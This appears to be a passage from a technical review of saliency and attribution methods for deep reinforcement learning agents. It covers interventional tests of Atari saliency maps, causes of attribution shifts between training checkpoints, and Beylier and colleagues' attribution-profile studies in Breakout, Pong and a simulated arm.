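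Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance are essentially unrelated, and that observers' impression of a link was an illusion. This is roughly right for object masking. But with blur maps, all five correlations in normal play are negative, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the frames were independent. The observers had noticed a real but weak relationship. It nearly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies, leaving only a slight effect for the first enemy. The original correlation therefore probably came from something else that varied with distance, such as the enemy's location on the board. Only the intervention could reveal this, although Atrey and colleagues note that checking for correlation is sometimes enough to reject a claim.

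This case removes the evidence for the third claim, that the agent has learned to avoid nearby enemies, but it does not prove that the agent lacks this ability. Behavioural experiments by Tosch and colleagues come closer to proving that. They trained their agents on a game in which the enemies follow a fixed timetable. When the researchers changed how the enemies moved, started them close to the player and disabled the jump that lets the player escape, an A2C agent soon died. Tosch and colleagues conclude that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

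The timetable also complicates the saliency test. If someone moves an enemy by hand, it jumps back to its scheduled place at the next step, so its displayed distance doesn't reliably indicate danger. If the agent in the saliency experiment had learned from the same timetable, it would have gained little by responding to distance, and a map that didn't vary with distance could have been accurate.

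### An accurate map of an agent that has memorised

Atrey and colleagues interpret changes in saliency by assuming that learned policies "should be semantically invariant" when someone edits the game. For example, an agent that has learned about tunnels should treat them the same way wherever they appear. This is a reasonable standard for a good agent, but many trained agents don't meet it.

Suppose a Breakout agent has learned only to move right when the twelfth column is empty. Hiding the gap in that column changes its action, so the gap is salient. If the wall shifts and the gap moves to the fifth column, hiding it has no effect, and the saliency disappears. The map is right both times, but a person who described the salient region as "a tunnel" rather than the twelfth column was wrong. A map could also stay bright at every tunnel, even if the agent never aims there, because the saliency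 method reacts to the edges of the gap.

A change in saliency alone therefore cannot show whether the map is inaccurate or people have misinterpreted it. To test the map, a researcher would have to edit the state to fill in the original tunnel, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the agent's action probabilities change as much as the map implies. To test the interpretation, they would have to move the tunnel and record where the ball goes. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's concepts may differ from those of the people watching it, and they think their method can reveal such a mismatch.

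An explanation can also fail because the agent has learned nothing general. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) trained an Amidar agent that seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. They tried to explain its moves by working out what it would have done in slightly different situations. The answers made no sense, and after much debugging they began to suspect the agent instead of their software. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player, and the score fell sharply each time. They compare the agent to an actor who leaves the stage because the script says so and has no idea what to do in a different play.

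### Exploratory or explanatory

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools, not explanatory ones. A map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent, but other evidence has to confirm it. Later researchers have repeated this conclusion, sometimes more strongly. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) takes the experiments to mean that people should not use maps alone to explain an agent's behaviour. Maier and colleagues (2026) cite the experiments as a reason to build systems with a known mechanism. Beylier and colleagues respond that repeated, controlled measurements can overcome many of these faults.

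The experiments support the conclusion as a rule for claims about concepts and strategies. They do not show that the maps misrepresented the networks. In the score experiment, the map worked as an exploratory tool should, because it pointed to a real dependence that few people would have guessed.

The evidence is also narrow, as it comes from one algorithm with default settings and two games. Atrey and colleagues chose their hypotheses by looking for unusual, interesting or popular behaviour, so the failure of all three does not show how often such claims fail in general. They describe both games as deterministic, although Tosch and colleagues report some random elements in their version of Breakout. Agents can do well in predictable games by memorising, and those trained in more varied environments might learn more general rules. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated interventions would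 not work well on agents with memory, because the effects of one could carry over to the next.

### Ruling out other reasons for failure

Later work has mostly applied the same idea to other games instead of repeating the three experiments. It has also had to deal with a weakness of the method: editing the state produces a properly drawn frame, but the agent may never have encountered such a state. If the agent then plays badly, the new game may be harder, or any unfamiliar frame might have confused it.

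Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already checked whether altered games are harder by training new agents on them. In one example, they filled in a single line segment of the Amidar board before play began, and the original agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude even though it had less to do. A new agent trained with one to four segments filled in earned 77 percent as much as the original agent did on the normal board, and one trained with random starting positions earned 90 percent. Difficulty therefore explains little of the original agent's failure. Removing enemies was an exception, since a new agent trained without them earned only 14 percent.

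Blüml and colleagues compared agents with human players. They edited the memory of the original Atari games, for example to stop all the cars in a game about crossing a road, and recruited more than a hundred people to play 15 games and one variation of each. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. The variations were probably not harder, given the human scores, but the comparison doesn't show which feature each agent relied on.

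An unfamiliar situation alone doesn't always make an agent fail. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 different angles, including some that the agent had probably never met in training. The agent generally coped, although its scores varied widely and it could do nothing with a ball that bounced horizontally forever.

The most informative edits break one correlation and leave the rest of the game looking normal. In Pong, agents can use the opponent's paddle as a shortcut for tracking the ball because the heights of the two have a correlation above 0.99. Hiding the paddle removes the shortcut, but also removes a familiar object from the screen. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* therefore includes a second test, in which the opponent remains visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. The researchers also trained agents on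 lists of objects instead of pixels. When they deleted the opponent from these lists, the agents learned to play well with or without a visible opponent, so the game can be won without the shortcut. They see the original agents' failures as a reason to doubt that saliency maps are faithful, even though the maps had correctly marked the opponent's paddle.

The same reasoning applies inside a network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. By moving the cheese and watching the network, they found 11 of 128 channels, or grids of internal activations, that seemed to track its position. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely action at a key junction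 changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

This second figure is a control that the Breakout experiment lacked. It measures how much the replacement disturbs the agent when the cheese's position stays the same, so the difference between 40 and 11 percent reflects the change in position. Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent towards parts of the maze by raising a single activation. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more reliably than any of their edits, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found.

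## Why attributions change when the policy changes

An *attribution shift*, a difference between the attributions of two checkpoints, does not always mean that the agent has come to rely more or less on a feature, although people who follow an agent through training often interpret it that way. Scores also change for other reasons, sometimes even when the output they explain is still exactly the same function of the input.

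### New weights and new states

Within one episode the network's weights stay fixed, so attributions change only because the state changes or, in an agent with memory, because the memory does. Engelhardt and colleagues found such a change in the Swimmer robot, whose SHAP scores suddenly reversed. Over the course of training, the weights change too, and the new policy takes the agent to new states. Averaging over many states doesn't separate these two effects, because each policy visits a different set of states.

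Let $A(\theta, D)$ be a feature's average score for a network with weights $\theta$ over a collection of states $D$. The shift from an old checkpoint (1) to a new one (2) is then

$$A(\theta_2,D_2)-A(\theta_1,D_1)=\underbrace{\big[A(\theta_2,D_1)-A(\theta_1,D_1)\big]}_{\text{new network, same states}}+\underbrace{\big[A(\theta_2,D_2)-A(\theta_2,D_1)\big]}_{\text{same network, new states}}$$

The second part can account for the whole shift. Suppose one output of a compressor controller computes

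$$F = 2p + d$$

where $p$ is how far the pressure is below its target and $d$ is how far demand is above its average. If both features average zero in the background, the SHAP score of each is its weight times its value. Early in training, the pressure swings by 0.5 either way, so its mean absolute score is 1.0. Then another output of the policy, which controls a second compressor, learns to regulate the pressure better. The swings shrink to 0.1 and the score falls to 0.2. Demand swings by 0.5 throughout, so its score stays at 0.5. Pressure has dropped from first place to second, although this output has learned nothing.

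The lower score correctly describes the plant's operation, because pressure now causes less of the variation in this output. But a given drop in pressure would still raise the output by as much as before. An engineer might wrongly conclude from the lower score that the controller had stopped responding to pressure, when the score reflects an improvement.

Rescaling the scores can change demand's score too, even though demand's weight and range have stayed the same. As a share of the total, demand's score rises from 33 to 71 percent. Engelhardt and colleagues instead divide scores by the standard deviation of the output. With that scaling, demand's score rises from 0.45 to 0.93 if the two features vary independently.

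If the output's weights change as well, the split depends on which change comes first. Suppose the weight on pressure also rises from 2 to 3. The mean absolute scores for pressure are then:

| | Old states (swings of 0.5) | New states (swings of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old network (weight 2) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| New network (weight 3) | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The total shift is −0.7. Changing the network first attributes +0.5 to the network and −1.2 to the states. Changing the states first attributes −0.8 to the states and only +0.1 to the network. Averaging the two orders gives +0.3 and −1.0, which are the Shapley values of a game whose two players are the network and the states. The four cells are more informative than the average because they show that the heavier weight makes little difference at the plant's current pressures.

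### A moving background

The identity above assumes that both checkpoints share a background distribution. If they don't, the same network can give the same state a different score. In the compressor example, suppose the pressure is 0.5 below target. If the background states come from an early policy that kept the pressure 0.3 below target on average, the score is $2 \times (0.5-0.3) = 0.4$. If they come from a later policy that keeps it on target, the score is 1.0.

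This matters especially for SVERL, the Shapley framework of Beechey and colleagues, because it fills in unknown features from the states that the current policy visits. Consider again the self-driving car whose network responds only to the arrow on a road sign. Its route has two signs, a right arrow with 10 miles and a left arrow with 2 miles, so the direction and the distance each score 0.25 at the first sign. Now suppose that a change elsewhere in the policy adds a third sign to the route, with a left arrow and 10 miles, and that the car passes all three equally often. Knowing the distance no longer settles which way the car will turn. At the first sign, the scores become

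$$\phi_{\text{direction}}=\tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac13)+(1-\tfrac12)\big]\approx 0.58,\qquad \phi_{\text{distance}}=\tfrac12\big[(\tfrac12-\tfrac13)+(1-1)\big]\approx 0.08$$

The car seems to have learned to read the arrow, but it was reading only the arrow all along.

### Growing confidence

A policy that chooses between two actions often computes the probability of the first with a sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the lead of its raw score over the other's. If feature $x_i$ enters $z$ with weight $w_i$, the gradient of the probability is

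$$\frac{\partial \sigma(z)}{\partial x_i} = w_i\,\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

At $z=0$, where the two actions are equally likely, the factor after $w_i$ is 0.25. At $z=4$, where the first action has a probability of 98 percent, it is about 0.018, so the gradient is a fourteenth as large even though the weight is the same. Perturbation scores for the probability shrink too. Raising the lead from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the probability, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds 0.03.

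Successful agents usually become more confident, so their attributions can fall for every feature. In any single state, this doesn't change how the features rank by gradient, because greater confidence scales all the gradients by the same factor. The ranking can still change when gradients are averaged over states. Suppose pressure decides the action in half of the states and demand decides it in the other half, each with a weight of 1. If the policy becomes confident only in the first half, the average gradient for pressure falls from 0.125 to 0.009, while the average for demand stays at 0.125.

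### Offsets that cancel out

Explaining the raw scores avoids this shrinkage but introduces another problem. A softmax policy turns the raw scores $z_a(s)$ into probabilities, and adding the same function $g(s)$ to all of them changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{z_a(s)+g(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)+g(s)}}=\frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every raw action score leaves a softmax policy unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of each raw score still changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. Shapley values are linear, so the attributions of $g$ are likewise added to those of every raw score.

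The two-action controller from the discussion of gradients scores running as $\tanh(d)$ and idling as $0.5p$, where $p$ is now surplus pressure. Adding $3p$ to both scores leaves its behaviour unchanged. But the slope of the running score with respect to pressure goes from 0 to 3, so pressure now appears to be a strong reason to run the compressor, even though more surplus pressure still makes running less likely.

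*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect by altering an image classifier so that its raw scores all depend strongly on the upper left corner of the image. Heatmaps based on those scores then consistently highlight that corner, but the network's output probabilities and the heatmaps based on them do not change.

That alteration was deliberate, and ordinary networks usually produce more sensible maps. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier's raw scores also form an implicit model of what each class of image looks like. The gradients became more structured when they trained networks to improve this implicit model, and less structured when they made it worse. They call single raw scores "meaningless on their own", which may be too strong, but a map based on one can change for reasons unrelated to the decision. In an agent,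 training that depends only on the action probabilities does not determine the offset, so the offset can drift between checkpoints.

One action's lead over another, meaning the difference between their raw scores, is a better output to explain because the offset cancels and the sigmoid does not flatten it. In the example, the slope of running's lead with respect to pressure is −0.5 with or without the offset. But the lead still grows with the policy's confidence. Doubling all the raw scores doubles the lead's attributions without changing which action scores highest.

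### Growing value estimates

In agents that estimate action values, the offset is the value of the state, which every action's estimate contains. The offset's share of an action value's attributions tends to grow as the agent collects more reward.

The Shapley values in a state add up to the difference between the agent's value estimate for that state and its average estimate. Beechey and Şimşek note that an untrained agent's estimates barely depend on the features, so the correct scores start near zero. As the agent learns which situations lead to reward, its estimates spread out and the scores grow. If better play later makes the range of returns ten times as wide, every score can become ten times as large while the relative importance of the features stays the same. Raising every estimate by the same amount would not change the scores, because the average would rise by that amount too.

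### Variation without progress

Attributions can also vary between checkpoints when the agent's performance is steady. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often an Atari agent's preferred action changes. In a typical deep Q-network, a single update changed it in about 10 percent of states. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, the figure was still about 5 percent. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 percent of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

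Each update uses a small batch of experience but adjusts weights that also determine the outputs for all other states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) describes how the resulting unintended changes in the value estimates and in the policy cause further changes in each other. A single update can change the agent's preferred action in roughly one state in ten, so a method that explains the preferred action would explain a different one in those states. A difference in attributions between two checkpoints means little unless it is larger than the differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

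Separate training runs also vary. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert in a taxi game, using the same data but different random seeds. They compared the networks' behaviour using model checking, which examines every state a policy can reach and the probability of every transition. Eighty-two networks behaved identically and always completed the required five jobs.

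Their gradient-based rankings of the ten features still differed. The taxi's horizontal coordinate ranked from second to fourth, and one coordinate of the passenger's destination ranked from sixth to ninth, though the same five features held the top five places in all 21 rankings that the researchers list. Someone who compared two of these networks as if they were an early and a late checkpoint could have mistaken the reordering for learning.

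The identical behaviour covers only the states the taxi reaches, but the rankings average over all states in the training data. The complete model of the game has 72,064 states, and the combined choices of five of the networks led to only 6,209. Some of the differences in ranking may come from unreached states where the networks would act differently. When Gross and colleagues lengthened the task to seven jobs, the success rates of those five networks ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The networks clearly differed internally, although this does not show that the rankings could have predicted which would fail. These networks were also trained on the same dataset. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents collect their own experience, so their attributions may vary more from run to run.

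### An explainer that lags behind

A method that learns to predict attributions, such as FastSVERL, can become outdated as the agent's policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek tested whether its explanation networks could keep up with an agent during learning. They again used the smallest version of Mastermind and repeated the experiment 20 times. For every update to the agent, they updated the explanation networks 1, 2, 10 or 50 times.

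All four settings began with a low error because the correct scores and the untrained explainer's outputs were both close to zero. At ratios of 1:1 and 2:1, the error in the scores for value estimates spiked when the agent's return rose sharply. At 10:1 and 50:1, it stayed relatively low throughout. The ratio made little difference to explanations of behaviour in a small grid game, possibly because the error was already low and came mainly from another source, such as training on data from earlier policies.

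The spikes come while the return is climbing, which is when an observer most wants to know what the agent has just learned. A slow explainer still partly describes the previous policy at that point, so a plot of its scores could show a feature becoming important well after the agent began to use it. The observer might then conclude that the improvement had some other cause. SHAP software that recalculates the scores for each checkpoint does not have this lag.

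### Comparing checkpoints fairly

Each of these causes calls for a different precaution:

| What can cause the shift | What a fair comparison needs |
|---|---|
| The policy visits different states | Scores for both networks on the same saved states |
| The background changes | One saved background for both networks |
| Confidence, an offset or the preferred action changes | The same output each time, such as the lead of one named action over another, with the action probabilities reported alongside |
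| Value estimates spread out | The spread of the estimates on the saved states, reported next to the scores |
| Updates and training runs vary | Several neighbouring checkpoints and several random seeds |
| A learned explainer lags | A new explainer for each frozen checkpoint, trained until its error settles |

The choice of saved states can affect the attribution scores. Beylier and colleagues collected frames from ten untrained and ten fully trained agents and kept 50 for each environment. Saved frames prevent gaps in the data, since an agent that never shoots in Space Invaders, for example, produces no frames with its own shots in them. When the researchers repeated their analysis of Breakout with new frames at each measurement, the overall pattern was similar. For two of the four algorithms, however, the size of the scores differed for the ball at around 1 million steps and for the bricks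 at around 4 million.

Comparing attributions on a fixed set of states can mislead when the new policy no longer visits those states. Updates made for other states keep changing the network's response to them, and the agent gets no new experience there to correct it. Schaul and colleagues connect their findings to experiments in which a copy of a good agent continued to train on data from the original agent's fixed policy. The copy often became unstable, probably because it extrapolated wrongly to situations the data did not cover and got no corrective experience of its own. An attribution shift on abandoned states may likewise reflect such drift and have no effect on how the agent now behaves. Saved states can also miss what the agent has learned. If only the new policy reaches a later stage of a game, old frames don't show what it does there.

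Saving states from both policies and scoring both networks on each set, as in the pressure table, reduces the problem. If attributions shift only on the old states, the change may not matter for current behaviour. A shift that appears only on the new states may reflect a skill the old policy never needed. However, the new states are outside the old network's training experience, so its scores on them are a weak baseline.

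A fixed background shared by both policies involves a similar compromise, because it replaces each policy's own states with a mixture that neither produces. An explainer can learn from stored experience if the software gives more weight to actions that the current policy would be likely to take. In the Mastermind experiment, this weighting reduced the error, but fresh data from the policy still gave more accurate results. The shared background is better for claims about how the network's response has changed. Each policy needs its own background if the claim is about what the agent relies on in the states it now encounters, but part of any shift in attributions will then come from the change in states.

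## Attributions measured throughout training

Several research groups have measured attributions throughout an agent's training. Early studies interpreted changes in attribution as signs of a new strategy or growing skill, but did little to test this. Beylier and colleagues later combined attribution measurements with tests of the agent's behaviour.

### Early work on strategy and human gaze

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, followed deep Q-networks as they learned Breakout. They saved each network 200 times, once every 100,000 updates, and repeated the training six times. A fully trained agent supplied the frames, so every checkpoint received the same inputs. The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation to score the ball, the paddle and the tunnel at the edge of the wall:

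$$r_o = \frac{R_o / A_o}{R_{\text{frame}} / A_{\text{frame}}}$$

Here $R_o$ is the relevance on object $o$, $A_o$ is the number of pixels it covers, and the denominator contains the same two quantities for the whole frame. An object with $r_o=1$ has the same relevance per pixel as the whole frame. Dividing by the total relevance corrects for value estimates growing during training, and dividing by the object's area lets us compare a small ball fairly with a larger paddle.

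The ball's relevance score rose first, and the paddle's rose a few checkpoints later. The tunnel's score began to climb after about 40 checkpoints and levelled off around the 80th. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret this as a shift to a tunnel-building strategy. In a smaller network with only one layer after its convolutional layers, the tunnel's score stayed low throughout training, and the network returned the ball only three times out of four.

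Gradient maps of the original six networks, however, showed no response to the tunnel at any stage, so a researcher who used only gradients would have seen no sign of a new strategy. The rise in relevance also does not prove that the agents aimed at the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues and Tosch and colleagues later found little evidence of deliberate tunnelling in agents trained with other algorithms.

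*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents' saliency maps with human gaze in six Atari games. A model trained on eye-tracking data from skilled players predicted where a person would look in frames from an agent's game. For PPO agents, the average correlation between blur-based saliency maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after. The untrained networks already responded to conspicuous parts of the picture, so learning accounts only for the increase.

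Similarity to human gaze also rose with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.813 across checkpoints. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, even if they are unrelated, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that small changes in similarity reliably predict changes in performance is too strong. A comparison of finished agents from several other algorithms avoids this problem, and similarity and score still had an average correlation of 0.631 over five games.

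A map's resemblance to human gaze measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Guo and colleagues point out that people can also keep track of an object without looking at it. Like Atrey and colleagues, they recommend treating the maps as a source of hypotheses to test.

### A profile of each agent's attributions

Beylier and colleagues released their study in November 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in 2026. It extends an earlier set of Pong experiments from *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024). Their protocol has five parts:

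- *Quantification*: they turn each heatmap into one number per object.
- *Controlled comparison*: they train groups of agents that differ in a chosen respect, such as the algorithm or the reward.
- *Behavioural tests*: they check whether a difference in attribution comes with a difference in what the agents do.
- *Tracking over training*: they repeat the measurement at many checkpoints.
- *Repetition with other methods*: they check whether other attribution methods give the same pattern.

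The measurement uses a fixed set of 50 frames in which labels mark the pixels of each object. For each frame, relevance propagation first works back from the output to the network's last hidden layer, which has 512 units in the video-game agents. To save time and reduce noise, the software keeps only the units with the most relevance and continues from those to the pixels. It then adds up the relevance on each object. In simplified form, the profile gives object $o$ the share

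$$h_o = \frac{R_o}{\sum_{o'} R_{o'}}$$

where $R_o$ is the relevance on the object's pixels and the sum runs over all labelled objects. Beylier and colleagues call this share the agent's "attention" to the object, although the networks have no attention mechanism of the kind that Mott and colleagues built.

The shares add up to 100 percent, so one object's share can rise just because another object's relevance has fallen, as happened to demand in the compressor example. An object's size also affects its share. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share was substantially higher even in untrained networks. The bricks in Breakout cover a much larger area than the ball, which may be one reason their share starts high and falls early in training.

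The profile also leaves out the background. In the Pong experiments, relevance propagation assigned most relevance to labelled objects, but the three other methods assigned more than 60 percent to the background, so their profiles describe less than half of each map. Beylier and colleagues also varied the number of frames from 5 to 200, which changed the exact shares but not the overall pattern.

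### Recolouring the bricks in Breakout

For their first study, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. A2C and PPO train a policy directly, while DQN (the standard deep Q-network) and QR-DQN estimate action values. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of just the average.

In Breakout, the bricks' and score display's shares of attribution at first fell for all four types of agent, while the ball's and paddle's shares rose. These changes came before the agents' scores noticeably improved. The bricks' share then climbed to about 60 percent for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20 percent for A2C and PPO.

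The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Changing the colour of the walls or the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

This is good evidence that the behaviour of the DQN and QR-DQN agents depends on how the bricks look. All the agents faced the same recoloured bricks, so the recolouring did not simply make the game harder. A lack of skill does not explain the failures either, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points in normal play, as A2C and PPO did, although DQN scored only about 200.

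The profile correctly showed which agents were more vulnerable, but the bricks' share was a poorer guide to the size of the loss. If the loss were proportional to that share, A2C and PPO should have lost about a third as much as the other two agents. Instead, a share of 20 percent corresponded to almost no loss.

The agents receive the game in shades of grey, so recolouring the bricks changes only their brightness, not their arrangement. The experiment doesn't show whether a DQN agent relies on the arrangement or just needs that part of the screen to have a familiar brightness. Either way, the result counts against the claim that the agent has learned what experts know, since a person who understands Breakout could play with bricks of any colour.

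The result gives some support to treating a change in attribution as a warning. The bricks' share rose on fixed frames, and the loss from recolouring approached 100 percent during training. The rise was a sign of fragility that the normal game score didn't reveal, since the QR-DQN agents in which it occurred scored as well as A2C and PPO.

### Other differences between the algorithms

The four algorithms also differ in the output that the profile explains. The remaining bricks show how many points the agent can still earn, so they affect the value of every action. In a network that estimates action values, the bricks could therefore receive a large share of the attribution even if they had little influence on which action it chose. The recolouring test makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation for DQN and QR-DQN, but part of the gap between 60 and 20 percent may still come from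 the difference in outputs.

Another difference is that DQN and QR-DQN train repeatedly on past steps stored in a replay memory, while A2C and PPO learn from recent experience. Beylier and colleagues varied the memory size from 100 to 1 million steps and trained three agents at each size. The bricks' share for DQN was about 25 percent with small memories and about 60 percent with large ones. At similar levels of performance, the agents with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

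This comparison is more convincing than the one between algorithms because the learning rule and the type of output stay the same. It also resembles an earlier finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues that the smallest of three replay memories led to less relevance on the tunnel. But memory size could affect the bricks' share and the agent's fragility separately. Researchers could test whether relying on the bricks causes the fragility by training DQN agents on bricks whose colour keeps changing and checking whether both the share and the loss fall.

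The researchers repeated the Breakout measurements with a perturbation method, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a frame. All three methods gave the bricks a large share of the attribution for DQN and QR-DQN. SmoothGrad also raised the bricks' share for A2C and PPO, possibly because the averaging spreads attribution from the ball and score display into the area of the bricks. A researcher using SmoothGrad alone might therefore have underestimated the difference between the algorithms.

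### What the significance tests show

To test whether profiles differ between algorithms, Beylier and colleagues used analysis of similarities. This test ranks all pairs of agents by the distance between their profiles, then compares pairs from different groups with pairs from the same group:

$$R = \frac{\bar r_{\text{between}}-\bar r_{\text{within}}}{n(n-1)/4}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average rank and $n$ is the number of agents, which was 40 for each game. $R$ is close to 0 if the grouping makes no difference, and 1 if any two agents from different groups are further apart than any two from the same group. $R$ was 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man.

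The p-value was 0.01 for every game. To obtain it, the software shuffles the group labels 99 times and counts the number of shuffles, $k$, that give an $R$ at least as large as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+99}$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which occurs when no shuffle matches the real grouping. The strength of the evidence may therefore differ across the four games even though their p-values are identical. The captions mark these results as "p < 0.01", which is impossible with this many shuffles.

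$R$ is more informative, but it measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how far apart they are. If every A2C agent gave the bricks exactly 20 percent and every PPO agent gave them 21 percent, and the rest of their profiles were also identical within each group, $R$ would be 1. The recolouring experiment is better evidence that the differences matter in practice.

### Two balls in Pong

The second study used custom versions of Pong to examine how rewards affect attribution. In every version, the agent earns a point when the main ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it misses that ball itself. The versions differ in what the second ball does:

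| Version | Movement of the second ball | Reward from the second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Single ball | No second ball | None |
| Distractor | Bounces off both paddles | None |
| Dual ball | Passes through the opponent's paddle | +1 for a hit, −1 for a miss |

The two balls start in the centre and move towards the same side, one upwards and one downwards, so the agent has to choose which to hit first.

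Beylier and colleagues trained 50 A2C agents on each version. The main ball had a larger share than the second ball in the distractor version and a smaller share in the dual-ball version. The profiles of the two groups separated almost perfectly, with $R=0.97$ and again the smallest possible p-value of 0.01. New agents trained with the balls' colours swapped showed the same pattern, so colour was not responsible.

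The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials with two balls. The agents hit the ball with the larger share more often. Agents trained with the distractor also sometimes hit the worthless ball, which had kept a smaller share in their profiles.

These results link attribution to behaviour, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward. The second ball's movement and reward both differ between the distractor and dual-ball versions. Comparing the two balls within the distractor version gives better control, because both bounce in the same way and only one earns points. But the opponent always follows the main ball, which could make that ball easier to track.

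The choice of ball supports the claim that behaviour depends on the feature, more strongly for the second ball than for the main one. An agent might locate the main ball from the opponent's paddle, as agents do in ordinary Pong, but no other object follows the second ball. Hiding one ball at a time would test this directly. Because agents had to choose between the two balls, their hits also provide some evidence that they had learned which one earned points. The profile also showed that the worthless ball still had some influence.

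Beylier and colleagues also followed ten agents per version during training. The displayed scores had the largest influence at first, then the balls, then the opponent's paddle and finally the agent's own paddle. The influence of the agent's own paddle rose as play improved, which fits the idea that the agent was learning to control it, but the timing alone is weak evidence. Hiding the paddle at several checkpoints would show whether the agent's play began to depend on it when its influence rose.

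### Fixed and moving buttons

In the third study, PPO agents controlled the muscles of a simulated human arm. They received images and *proprioception*, information about the body itself, such as joint angles and forces. In one task, a screen showed a colour and the agent had four seconds to press the matching button. In another, the agent used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car.

In the parking task, the share of proprioception rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and the share of vision rose later, as more of the reward came from parking the car. In the button task, proprioception kept the larger share. Beylier and colleagues suspected that agents had memorised the buttons' positions, as a person does who types without looking at the keys. So they trained other agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres.

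After 50 million steps, the buttons had a larger share in the agents trained with moving buttons ($p = 0.009$). The study gives the number of agents behind its training curves as three in some places and ten in others, but the reported statistics imply ten agents in each group for this comparison. The researchers used a t-test for independent groups, which is appropriate because each agent was a separate training run. The reported effect size of 1.31 standard deviations gives

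$$t = 1.31\times\sqrt{10/2}\approx 2.93$$

With 18 degrees of freedom, this gives the reported p-value. A paired test would have required a meaningful way to match each agent in one group with one in the other.

The larger share for the buttons could mean that the agents had learned to look for them, or it could be typical of agents that have not yet mastered the task. Agents with moving buttons had an average performance score of −4.5, compared with 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons, so the two groups differed greatly in competence as well as in training conditions. Comparing the groups at checkpoints with similar scores would help to separate the two explanations.

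High scores with moving buttons would have been strong evidence that agents were using their view of the buttons, because memorised positions would no longer be enough. The scores were low, so this evidence is missing. For the agents trained with fixed buttons, the simplest test of memorisation is to move the buttons after training and see whether the arm still reaches for the old positions.

Repeating the analysis with gradients gave weaker results. The buttons again received a larger share of the attribution on average in the agents trained with moving buttons, but Beylier and colleagues call the difference inconclusive because $p$ was above 0.01. With relevance propagation, $p$ had been only slightly below that threshold. The study shows that attribution to the buttons differed between the two groups, at least under one method. It does not establish that either group's behaviour depended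 on seeing the buttons, or that the agents trained with fixed buttons had a fault.

### Heatmaps compared by eye

Many researchers still judge checkpoints by looking at a few heatmaps. For *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five kinds of agent for a million steps on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. Some agents received an extra reward for curiosity. One of them, the ICM agent, earned this reward by reaching situations that its own model of the game predicted poorly.

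Pandev made Grad-CAM and relevance maps at five checkpoints, from the start of training to step 995,000, and compared them visually. The main comparison is between ICM and DQN. According to Pandev, the ICM maps gradually concentrate on platform edges and collectible objects, while the DQN maps remain diffuse and often highlight the wrong places. Pandev concludes that curiosity leads to stronger development of attention.

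Pandev chose these two agents because their maps contrasted clearly, which exaggerates the typical difference between agents with and without curiosity. DQN's reward also stayed low and flat throughout training, so the comparison is between an agent that learned something and one that barely learned. Any successful agent might have produced tidier maps than DQN. PPO would have been a better comparison because it learned well without a curiosity reward.

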